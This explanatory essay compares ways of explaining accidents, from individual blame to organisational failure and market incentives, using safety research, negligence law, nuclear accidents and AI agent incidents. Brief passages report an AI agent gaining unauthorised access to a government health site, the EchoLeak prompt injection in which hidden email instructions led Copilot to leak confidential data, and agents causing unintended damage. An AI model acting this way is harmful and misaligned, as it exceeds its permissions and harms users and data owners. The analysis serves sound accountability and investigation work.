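# Individual carelessness or misaligned incentives: how AI accidents are explained, and what each explanation leads to

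## The competing explanations and why the choice matters

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, people tend to attribute it to a careless person, a badly run organisation, or a market that rewards companies for hurrying. The same explanations have competed for decades after accidents in nuclear plants, hospitals and aircraft, and most of the vocabulary comes from those fields. The choice matters because each explanation suggests a different remedy and leaves a different party to pay for it.

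### One accident, explained three times

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to pay its customers' invoices. The evening before the launch, an engineer skips a six-hour test that would have shown that the agent pays any invoice marked "final notice", genuine or not. Within a week, fraudsters steal $3 million from the customers' accounts.

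One explanation is individual carelessness, meaning that one person failed to take the care a competent person in the same job would have taken. In this account, the engineer knew the rules required the test and had time to run it, but went home without doing so. The company should then discipline or retrain the engineer.

A second explanation is organisational failure, in which procedures, staffing, communication or supervision break down. This can happen even when nobody was careless. Here one engineer could launch the product alone, nobody checked that the test had run, and four teams shared the only machine that could run it. On this explanation, the company should buy a second machine, require a second signature and have a supervisor look at the results.

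The third explanation is misaligned incentives, meaning rewards and penalties that let a person or firm benefit from an unsafe choice while others bear much of the harm. A rival planned to launch in the same week, the managers' bonuses depended on the launch date, and the contract left customers to bear the loss of the stolen money. Under this explanation, the remedies come from outside the company. The company could be made liable for the loss, a regulator could require the test, or rivals could agree that all of them will run it, so that none loses a week by testing alone.

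These accounts don't conflict. The engineer skipped the test, the company let one person launch, and the contract shifted the loss. But an investigator who looks only at the engineer will recommend a warning letter, and the next engineer will face the same queue for the machine and the same rival.

Safety writers call the skipped test the active failure, the unsafe act closest in time to the accident, usually committed by an operator. They call the one-person launch a latent condition, a weakness in design, procedure or management that was present before the accident and made the active failure more likely or worse. Production pressure is their term for pressure from schedules, budgets or rivals to deliver faster or more cheaply. The $3 million is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity.

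### The person and the system

The distinction between active failures and latent conditions owes much to the psychologist James Reason, who contrasted two approaches to error in *Human error*, a British Medical Journal article (2000). Followers of the person approach look at the unsafe acts of nurses, surgeons and others in direct contact with the patient, and trace them to forgetfulness, inattention, carelessness or recklessness. Followers of the system approach assume that people will err even in the best organisations. After an accident with a hazardous technology, they care more about why its barriers against error failed than about who made the mistake.

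Reason pictured the barriers as slices of Swiss cheese. An alarm, a watchful colleague and a written procedure each stop most hazards but have holes that open, close and move. Harm follows when the holes in many slices briefly line up. The holes made by active failures are usually brief. Latent conditions can make holes that last for years, and they also provoke active failures, for instance through understaffing or time pressure. Reason thought that nearly all adverse events combine the two. He preferred to work on latent conditions because an organisation can find and repair them before anyone comes to harm, whereas the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee.

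Reason had two main complaints against the person approach. First, people who expect blame don't report their mistakes, so nobody learns where mistakes recur. Second, the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, even the best, so dismissing one person leaves the cause in place for the next. He noted that assessors in aviation maintenance had judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless. That figure is a judgement about one trade, so it doesn't show how many lapses at an AI company would be blameless. Reason wanted a just culture, a policy that excuses honest error so that people report it but still punishes recklessness, and investigators have tests for telling the two apart.

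His list of person-approach remedies does not match the invented case neatly. Besides discipline and retraining, it includes writing another procedure and threatening litigation, either of which can be mistaken for a deeper reform. The distinction depends on whom the remedy acts on. A memo telling engineers again to run the test places another demand on them, while launch software that will not start without a test result changes the conditions they work in. Similarly, a lawsuit against the engineer does not change the company's incentives.

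Reason's system also covers only what is inside the organisation. He named the targets of safety work as the person, the team, the task, the workplace and the institution, which does not include external pressures such as a rival's earlier launch date. An investigator who works only from this list may therefore never examine the incentives. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* makes the broader point that the assumptions in an accident model shape the analysis and so its result. Its example from the 1930s is the domino model, which depicted an accident as five falling dominoes, four of them mainly concerned with the person.

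### Accidents that care cannot prevent

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will fail however careful people are, and that extra warnings and safeguards may create new kinds of accident because they add complexity.

Such a system has two defining properties. Its parts interact in complex ways, so two small failures can combine into something no designer or trainer foresaw. It is also tightly coupled, meaning that it has little slack and a failure spreads before anyone can understand it and step in. Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, gives examples that separate the two properties. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and engineers can see what gave way when it fails. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can fill in for an absent teacher and a mistaken decision can be corrected later. A nuclear plant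 is both complex and tightly coupled. In the purest case of a normal accident, which Perrow also called a system accident, no designer, manager or operator did anything seriously wrong. Disciplining people would then achieve nothing, and more supervision would achieve little. Perrow's remedy was to redesign such systems, scale them back or, where one failure could kill hundreds, abandon them.

The engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) dispute this pessimism in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They accept that complexity and tight coupling raise the risk, but object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, meaning backup parts and additional safety devices. Redundancy adds complexity, but replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or loosening the coupling does not. The designers of air traffic control loosened the coupling by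 dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues also observe that designers choose complex, tightly coupled systems because these often do more and run more efficiently, although simpler designs can usually reach the same basic goals. If they are right, some of the risk that seems inherent in a technology exists because someone had reasons to trade safety for performance.

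Perrow's theory of "normal" accidents covers fewer accidents than the name may suggest. He thought system accidents were rare, and that far more often a component fails in a way that people could have prevented. He put even the Bhopal gas leak and the Exxon Valdez oil spill outside his theory, because designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes. To explain why preventable accidents still happen, he pointed to production pressure, investigators with an interest in the result, and what he called the socialisation of risk. As an example of the last, he describes a large reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. It found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by judging risks well, so it cut its property inspectors and encouraged the rest to sign up risky properties for the premiums. Losses rose, but the currency gains more than covered them, and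 the public suffered more fires and explosions. This is an externality, and it can cause accidents even when no inspector is careless. Perrow doesn't name the firm or give any figures, so the story illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

### Negligence as a sum

American courts have a test of sufficient care that can take such costs into account. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit federal appeals court about a barge that sank in New York harbour in January 1944. The barge's attendant had gone ashore at five in the afternoon. At about two the next afternoon, a tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster secured the mooring lines badly, and the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

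Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty to take precautions depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable when

B < P × L.

Lawyers call this the Hand formula. The court thought it fair to require a bargee on board during the working hours of daylight in a crowded wartime harbour, with its "inevitable haste and bustle", and it left the barge's owner to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. The competing explanations already appear in this ruling, which describes a bargee who invented a story to cover his absence, an employer with a duty to keep the barge attended, and a port where work was rushed.

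The formula can also give different results for the firm and the employee. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $1,000 million accident by 2 percentage points, from 3% to 1%. Because the precaution reduces the risk without removing it, P stands for the reduction, and P × L is 0.02 × $1,000 million, or $20 million. That is twice the burden, so a firm that omits the precaution is negligent. But if the firm would bear only $50 million of the loss, its own expected saving is 0.02 × $50 million, or $1 million.

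| | Loss counted | Expected loss avoided | Cost of precaution | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1,000 million | $20 million | $10 million | +$10 million |
| The firm | $50 million | $1 million | $10 million | −$9 million |

A firm that looks only at its own accounts skips the precaution. An employee who follows the firm's plan, which omits it, may work as any competent colleague would. The firm is negligent under the formula even if the employee is not careless, and retraining the employee would not change either row of the table.

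Making the negligent firm pay for the whole accident would close the gap, but courts often cannot do this. The firm may go bankrupt first, the victims may fail to prove what harmed them, or the law may cap the damages, as maritime law did for the tug's owner in the barge case. In the example, the precaution pays for itself only if the firm expects to pay at least $500 million, half of the loss. One proposal for AI companies is strict liability. As the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) explains in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, this makes a company liable for harm regardless of negligence or intention, much as a tiger's owner is liable for anyone it hurts. Victims would not have to argue over B, P and L, but strict liability would do little to change the incentives of a firm with only $50 million to lose.

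### Who prefers which explanation, and the model as a suspect

Several explanations can be true of one accident, so the people involved can stress the one that harms them least. In his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow described how owners and managers choose their labels. They most like to call an accident "unique", meaning a freak event, such as a giant earthquake, for which nobody is liable. Failing that, they prefer "discrete", meaning that one part or one operator failed and the owner can promise that it will not happen again. They avoid "calculated risk", because a calculation implies that somebody knew of the risk, and "normal accident", because using it concedes that another will come. Individual carelessness fits the "discrete" label well, because the company can dismiss the engineer and keep selling the product.

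Blaming incentives can be convenient too. An executive who says that competition forced the company to move fast is blaming something nobody can sue. Whether competition is that powerful is a question for economic models of races between companies. People who leave AI companies tend to combine the explanations. David Robinson, who resigned in 2026 from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, blamed its safety culture (the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk in daily work), but Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he also thought the speed of work there had made reform from inside nearly impossible.

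In AI accidents, unlike the 1944 harbour case, blame can also fall on the model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. After an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health site in 2026, a company spokesman said that its "models took actions we did not intend". *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026), an Irish Times column, quotes him and responds that OpenAI's staff chose the assignment and designed the guardrails. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) also object to the vocabulary. A "misaligned" model is one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intended (the word has nothing to do with misaligned incentives). They argue that investigators who start from such behaviour,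 rather than from managers' decisions, risk "building the company's defense for it".

Their warning resembles Reason's. The model takes the operator's place at the sharp end, its action is the active failure, and retraining it leaves the other holes open, just as retraining a nurse does. The case against the company is if anything stronger than the case against a hospital, because a flaw in a model is a latent condition created by the developer's own work, whereas a hospital does not make its nurses. Nguyen and colleagues are less convincing when they describe a model's outputs as simply the result of human processes and decisions. The outputs do come from those processes and decisions, but a developer can make every decision about training and still not know what the model will do, and how much care the developer owed depends partly on what it could have foreseen.

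McCabe writes in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that courts have yet to fully test how existing law applies to AI, especially where intent and knowledge are hard to prove. The Hand formula does not depend on intent, but it does require a value for P, the probability of harm. A developer whose models have already broken into other people's systems will find it hard to argue that P was close to zero.

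## How investigators decide between them

Accident investigators usually start with the person closest to the harm and work outwards, but their methods differ in how far they go. Some only help decide whether one employee deserves punishment, while others cover the supervisor, the regulator and the market.

### Judging one person's act

To run a just culture, an organisation has to draw a line between honest error and recklessness. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), guidance from an international aviation safety network, sets out a decision tree that Reason published in 1997. An accident usually involves several unsafe acts, and the investigator takes each one through the tree separately:

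1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, the case may be sabotage, and the company will probably hand it to the police.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or drugs? Someone with a medical reason is less to blame than someone who took them for pleasure.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, the act may be a reckless violation. Otherwise it is a "system-induced" violation.
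4. Could an equally motivated, competent and qualified person have made the same error in similar circumstances? This is the substitution test. If the answer is no, the investigator checks whether poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the error, and considers negligence only if none of them does.
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? Someone who has passed the substitution test remains blameless, but a history may point to a need for training or counselling.

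In the substitution test, the investigator tells the person's peers how events looked at the time and asks whether they would have behaved differently. If they answer "probably not", blame is inappropriate. Reason later added a foresight test that comes first. The investigator asks whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a serious error more likely, such as working a double shift to the point of exhaustion. Even a "yes" does not establish blame, since an employer may have ordered the double shift.

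In the invented example, the engineer knew the rule and deliberately skipped the six-hour test, but did not mean to help thieves. The verdict then depends on whether the procedure was workable. If the test machine was free that evening, the violation may have been reckless. If other teams had booked it until morning, the violation was system-induced. The investigator learns which from the machine's booking log, not from the engineer's character.

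In a foreword to the guidance, Reason put the culpable share across several aviation organisations at around 10%, similar to the figure for maintenance lapses, but cited no study.

Investigators can use the tree to judge a person, but for little else. A finding of "system-induced violation" clears the engineer without showing who should have bought a second machine. If everyone on a team skips the same check, each person passes the substitution test because their colleagues would have done the same, and a dangerous habit looks blameless. Sociologists call this normalisation of deviance when the habit forms because nothing has gone wrong yet. Some organisations have revised the method. The University of Maryland Medical System (2020), for instance, tells its hospital managers to console, coach or correct the employee and, in every case, to assess the system for failure. The safety scholar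 Sidney Dekker, quoted in Darby's *Paradoxes of Accountability* (2012), objected more broadly that "pigeonholing human acts" does not take an organisation very far.

### Sorting causes by level

In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) tried to make Reason's Swiss cheese model usable. They admired the model but objected that Reason had never defined the holes. To identify them, they went through more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, then refined their list with data from the army, the air force and civil agencies. An investigator using the resulting system, HFACS, works back from the accident and assigns each cause to a category on one of four levels.

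| Level | Categories | Example from aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based, decision and perceptual errors; routine and exceptional violations | A crew absorbed by a burnt-out warning light fails to notice that the aircraft is descending |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Mental and physical states, limits of ability, poor teamwork, poor readiness for duty | A pilot flies with a heavy cold |
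| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violations | A scheduler pairs a dictatorial captain with a timid junior co-pilot |
| Organisational influences | Resource management, organisational climate, operational process | Managers cut training to save money |

HFACS partly makes up for what the substitution test misses by distinguishing routine violations from exceptional ones. Shappell and Wiegmann compare a driver who always does 64 mph in a 55 mph zone, because the police tolerate it, with one who does 105 mph once. When investigators classify a violation as routine, they must look higher in the chain of command for whoever is failing to enforce the rule.

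The top level also includes an "operational process" category, which covers time pressure, work schedules and incentive systems, so an investigator can record that managers rewarded speed. But the 2000 version of HFACS, like Reason's list, ends at the company's upper management, so an investigator can fill in all four levels without asking why the company benefited from speed.

### Drift towards the boundary

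The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen put that question at the centre of his work. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured a workplace as a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, a workload that staff will not accept, and the limit of safe performance. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the limit of safe performance.

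The movement is hard to notice. People try small variations in how they work and keep those that save money or effort. When someone weakens one layer of protection, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. How far each person can safely go depends on what others have already done to the remaining layers, which that person usually cannot see.

Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced the accident to decisions people had made at different times and places about passenger numbers, lorry loads, crew working patterns, the timetable and the ship's transfer to Zeebrugge, which changed how it docked. They were all trying to run their own part of the operation cheaply, and none of them could see the combined effect of their decisions.

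His account casts doubt on two habits of investigators. The first is treating a broken rule as evidence of carelessness. Rasmussen observed that people practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by doing so. After almost any accident, then, an investigator can find someone who broke a rule by following normal practice. The second habit is looking for the one act that set off the accident. If the organisation was already close to the limit, another ordinary variation in behaviour could still have set it off had that act been prevented.

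Rasmussen also extended the search beyond the company to regulators, industry associations and the government. When he mapped tanker and ferry accidents this way, he found that competition in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s had neutralised the insurers and national administrations that were supposed to check the shipowners. This explanation is based on incentives, but other people can test it because it names particular bodies and what they stopped doing.

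He expected little from safety campaigns, which hold back the drift only while they last, or from wider safety margins, which people tend to adapt to and use up. He preferred to show workers and managers where the limit is and let them practise near it.

Almost any accident can look like the end of a drift in hindsight, which is the weakness of the drift model. Rasmussen described the pressures that cause drift but gave no measure of their strength. To show that a company drifted, an investigator needs records from before the accident that show, for example, the time and budget for testing shrinking over a series of launches.

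### Looking for the missing control

Nancy Leveson of MIT, one of Perrow's critics in the debate over normal accidents, developed a procedure called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Causality Model and Processes) that addresses similar questions. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a problem of control. People first decide which limits the system must stay within, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Someone or something then has to enforce each limit.

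Leveson calls anyone or anything that enforces a safety limit a controller. It may be an operator, a piece of software, a manager or a regulator. A controller acts on a picture of the current situation and needs feedback to keep that picture accurate. A regulator that never receives reports of near misses lacks this feedback, as does an operator with a broken pressure gauge. After an accident, the analyst works upwards from the physical process and asks at each level what limit the controller should have enforced, why its action seemed right, and what feedback was missing.

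The method can explain accidents in which nothing broke. Leveson's examples include the first Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander. Their parts all worked as designed, but the combination destroyed the spacecraft. An investigator looking for a failed part or a careless operator would have found little to report.

Leveson divides the causes of accidents into three levels. The lowest level contains the events, such as an explosion. The middle level contains the conditions that directly produced them, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who noticed nothing. The highest level contains systemic factors, such as production pressure, complacency and poor feedback. She argues that work on the highest level prevents the most accidents, because the same systemic factors recur throughout an industry while the events rarely repeat.

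Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* points out that STAMP requires a lot of work because the analyst must model the whole control structure. The evidence for it is also still limited. Leveson, who invented the method, writes that scientific comparisons with the traditional tools are only beginning.

### One wrongly set permission

An invented case shows how the findings can differ. An engineer at a retailer sets up an AI agent to find duplicate customer records. The agent only needs to read the database, but the engineer, ten hours into a shift, leaves its permissions on the default setting, "full access". The agent deletes 40,000 accounts that look like duplicates.

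A colleague had approved the set-up, one of sixty approvals that day, on a form that did not list permissions. Their manager knew of two earlier mistakes with the same menu. The retailer had dropped its weekly permissions check to meet a launch date, and the agent software's vendor had made full access the default because new customers disliked a long set-up. No law required anyone to report the earlier mistakes.

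| Fact | HFACS finding | STAMP finding |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer left the menu on "full access" | Unsafe act: skill-based error | The engineer believed that the agent could only read, and the screen gave no sign that it could also delete |
| The engineer was ten hours into a shift | Precondition: mental fatigue | Only one tired person's attention stood between the agent and the live data |
| The colleague handled sixty approvals that day | Unsafe supervision: planned inappropriate operations | The form left out permissions, so the approver could not enforce any limit on them |
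| The manager knew of two earlier mistakes | Unsafe supervision: failure to correct a known problem | Feedback reached the manager, who did not change the menu |
| The retailer dropped its weekly check | Organisational influence: time pressure | The retailer removed its only means of finding a wrong permission |
| The vendor made full access the default | No category | Nobody required the vendor to make the narrowest permission the default |
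| No law required a report | No category | The regulator had no feedback on which to base a rule |

An investigator using HFACS would probably recommend shorter shifts, fewer approvals per person and bringing back the weekly check, and the retailer would pay for all of it. A STAMP analyst would add a new default setting, a form that lists permissions and a duty to report, so the vendor and the regulator would also have work to do. A thoughtful HFACS user could notice the default too, but none of the HFACS categories would prompt them to.

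To judge whether the engineer was careless, which the STAMP findings do not address, the investigator would have to return to the substitution test. They could run it almost literally by showing ten colleagues the same menu at the end of a long shift and counting how many changed the setting.

### Why two investigators may disagree

Colleagues who judge the retailer's engineer will usually know that 40,000 accounts disappeared, and knowing this distorts their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was, and outcome bias leads people to judge a decision by how it turned out.

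Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) measured how the severity of an injury affects judgments of the care that preceded it in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*. They took 21 cases in which patients had been harmed under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. They asked 112 anaesthetists, none of whom knew the purpose of the study, to rate the care. When the injury changed from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. When it changed from permanent to temporary, the share rose by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

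The substitution test relies on this kind of peer judgement. The experiment suggests that peers will be harshest after the worst accidents, which are also the most likely to be fully investigated. An investigator can reduce the bias by asking peers what they would have done before telling them the outcome. This is easy when the accident is a little-known slip, but nearly impossible after a widely reported disaster.

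Leveson argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that an investigator can always add an earlier event to the chain of causes, so the choice of a "root cause" depends on where the investigator stops. Those who want someone to blame tend to stop when they find a suitable candidate. When Leveson reviewed recent aerospace accidents involving software, she found that most of the reports blamed someone, usually the operators, and stopped without explaining why the operators had erred.

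Even when investigators agree that two events happened, they can explain the link between them in several ways. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, in Colombia, wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of how the pilot's intention led to the wrong entry. One is that the captain skipped a check by the other pilot. Others are that the paper chart gave Rozo the identifier "R" while the computer required the full name, that the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers, and that no worldwide standard for navigation databases existed. These explanations fit the events equally well but hold different parties responsible.

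This arbitrariness also affects accident statistics. Shappell and Wiegmann cite estimates that human error plays a part in 70 to 80% of aviation accidents, and *Hindsight Bias*, a chapter in the textbook *Behind Human Error*, gives a typical figure of over 70% for large complex systems. These percentages partly reflect where investigators stopped looking for causes, so they are poor evidence that most accidents come from carelessness.

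Investigators may sort the same facts differently even when they use a fixed list of categories. *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system* (Olsen and Shorrock, 2010) reports three studies at an air traffic control unit, using a version of HFACS adapted by the Australian Defence Force. The studies compared the codes that many people gave to the same two incident reports, one person's codes with those of the original analysts, and the codes that four people gave to the same material months apart. Agreement was low in all three, even on the broad categories. These results come from one adaptation at one unit, so they don't show that HFACS as a whole is unreliable, and its inventors had reported good agreement in their own work. Still, a company that counts "organisational influences" across its incidents should first check that two people classify them the same way.

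### The case for stopping sooner

In *Are We Casting the Net Too Widely in Our Search for the Factors Contributing to Errors and Accidents?* (1999), Reason himself worried that investigators were searching too far from the accident. He argued that remote factors explain little about any particular accident, that managers can seldom change them, and that many organisations share them without coming to harm. A longer inquiry will always find more remote factors, but only causes closer to the event distinguish the day of the accident from an ordinary day.

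Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) took up the complaint in *Who Moved My (Swiss) Cheese?*, a paper on transport investigations. They feared that investigators who applied Reason's model mechanically would look for latent conditions even when these had mattered little. Blame would then move from the operator to the manager, and nobody would learn much about why the operator had made the mistake.

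The criticism applies to explanations that cite competition. If every company in an industry is in a hurry, hurry cannot explain why one of them had an accident at a particular time, but it may still explain how many accidents the industry has. Suppose that hurry raises the chance of a serious mistake from 1 in 1,000 launches to 2 in 1,000. Then 998 of every 1,000 hurried launches go well, and no investigator can show that hurry caused either of the two mistakes, even though there would have been only one without it. Detecting such a cause takes a comparison of many launches, or of companies under different amounts of pressure, rather than a single investigation.

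Regulators seem to worry more about investigations that stop too soon. According to the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), they have called for more rigorous analyses that reach underlying causes, and for a culture of learning rather than blame.

### Investigating an AI agent

When an AI agent causes harm, the investigator must also explain what the agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for this that draws on HFACS and similar methods and sorts causes into three groups.

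System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the model's training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its users and tools. Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as a vague task, a misleading web page or a tool with too many privileges. Cognitive errors are failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. They are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they result from system and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only for flaws visible in the agent's output and behaviour, and do not assume that it has a human-like mind.

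In the retailer's case, "full access" would count as excessive tool access, a contextual factor. The lack of any automatic block on mass deletion would be a system factor, because it lies in the scaffolding. If the agent had treated two relatives at one address as the same customer, that would be an error of understanding. Ezell and colleagues mention a similar real case, in which an agent with remote access to its user's computer made changes the user had not intended and left the machine unusable.

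To choose between such causes, investigators need three kinds of record:

- Activity logs show everything that went into and came out of the model and the components around it, including any reasoning the model wrote out before acting.
- System documentation gives the exact version of the model and the recent changes to it. For serious cases, investigators may also need access to the model itself so that they can re-run the incident.
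- Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent obtained access, and what state the tool was in before and after.

In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. With only the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's requests, or distinguished them and complied anyway. The first fault would call for a clearer separation between trusted and untrusted text, and the second for a change in how the model treats commands it should refuse. The logs and reasoning traces might show which fault occurred, although a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

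Outsiders seldom have these records. The public incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include logs. Developers have the logs but little incentive to share findings that reflect badly on them, and they are unsure what legal liability sharing would create. The logs may also contain users' private information. Some records are not kept for long. In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some business customers had agreements under which it normally stored nothing. An investigator who hears of an incident after six weeks may therefore find no log.

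Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, or longer where an agent handles purchases or financial decisions, and give investigators secure access to the systems involved. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk to report serious incidents, and a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice called for an analysis of root causes. The EU had not explained how to do this analysis when Ezell and colleagues wrote.

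Their framework, however, has no equivalent of the two HFACS levels for supervision and the organisation. A weak filter for malicious emails counts as a system factor, but the company's reason for releasing the product with that filter is not among the causes. The recommended records would not reveal the reason either, since they do not include budgets, launch schedules or messages between managers. An investigator could have every log and a full account of the agent's behaviour and still be unable to tell whether an engineer was careless or the company had chosen not to delay the release.

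## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl: from operator error to design and safety culture

The two most studied accidents in nuclear power happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. In both cases, operators made serious mistakes, and investigators later found letters and memos in which engineers had warned of the danger. Logs and instrument readings alone were not enough to establish who was to blame.

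### What the operators at Three Mile Island could see

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, a relief valve opened to let off steam, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

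A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the electrical signal to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators saw the light go out and assumed the valve was shut.

The operators also misjudged how much water was in the reactor. No instrument measured the level in the reactor vessel, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. Because the valve at the top of that tank was open and steam was forming elsewhere in the circuit, the level in the tank rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically and would have kept the core covered. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. About half the core melted, but little radioactivity escaped from the plant.

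Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, showed visitors a film that blamed "a complex combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures". Time's *Human error is to blame* describes the film and suggests that the company might have to edit it. The main inquiry supported much of the film's list of causes, although the company had an obvious interest in spreading the blame.

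President Carter gave that inquiry to a twelve-member commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979. It agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident by cutting back the pumps. It then asked why they had done so, and found poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. It especially criticized the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose officials had come to believe that the equipment was safe enough and paid too little attention to the people running it.

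The commission's best evidence came from Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, and the operators also saw the pressuriser level rise and cut back the emergency pumps. They were lucky, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and someone noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned his colleagues in a memo that the same mistake could be disastrous elsewhere, and urged them to send operators clear instructions. The company had still not sent any when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island thirteen months after the memo.

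Davis-Besse was in effect an unplanned substitution test. The crews there and at Three Mile Island worked for different companies but had the same misleading reading and made the same mistake, which is hard to explain by the carelessness of either crew.

Other investigators mostly agreed. GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and reported that most of them blamed a combination of equipment faults, training, design and procedures. The NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

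### Inspection by rivals

American utilities responded in December 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice and gives the plant a grade. INPO also collects reports of faults and near misses and circulates them to all its members, as nobody had done with the Davis-Besse memo.

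INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant. It does not publish its grades, but it shares them with the chief executives of the other utilities, so a badly run plant embarrasses its chief executive in front of his peers. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

This changes when a utility pays for poor practice. The owners of Three Mile Island had already lost heavily, since the ruined reactor had been in commercial service for only three months. But a penalty that comes only after an accident does little to influence managers who think an accident is practically impossible. A worse grade and a higher insurance premium, by contrast, come while the plant is still running normally.

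The utilities also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Another meltdown anywhere in the country could have led regulators to close all their reactors, so each depended on the others to operate safely. Most were regional monopolies, so they could spend time and money on safety without losing sales to competitors.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American plants fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s, and reactors' output rose from less than 60% of their maximum to about 90%. It is unclear how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because in the same years the NRC tightened its rules, utilities bought control-room simulators and staff gained experience. There were also no American plants outside INPO to compare with.

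INPO's reviews also missed problems, including one at Davis-Besse, the plant with the early warning. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The owner later admitted that its managers had put production first.

### The test at Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel of the United Nations' International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), published two reports on the causes of the Chernobyl accident. The later one, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), is known as INSAG-7 and includes translations of two Soviet investigations.

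The crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine, as it slowed after a power cut, could drive the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat. At 00:28 on 26 April 1986 the power dropped to about 30 megawatts. They could raise it only to about 200, with most of the control rods withdrawn, and went ahead with the test. At 01:23:40 the engineer at the controls pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons that remain uncertain. The power surged within seconds and the reactor exploded. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, two workers died that night and 28 people died of radiation sickness in the following weeks.

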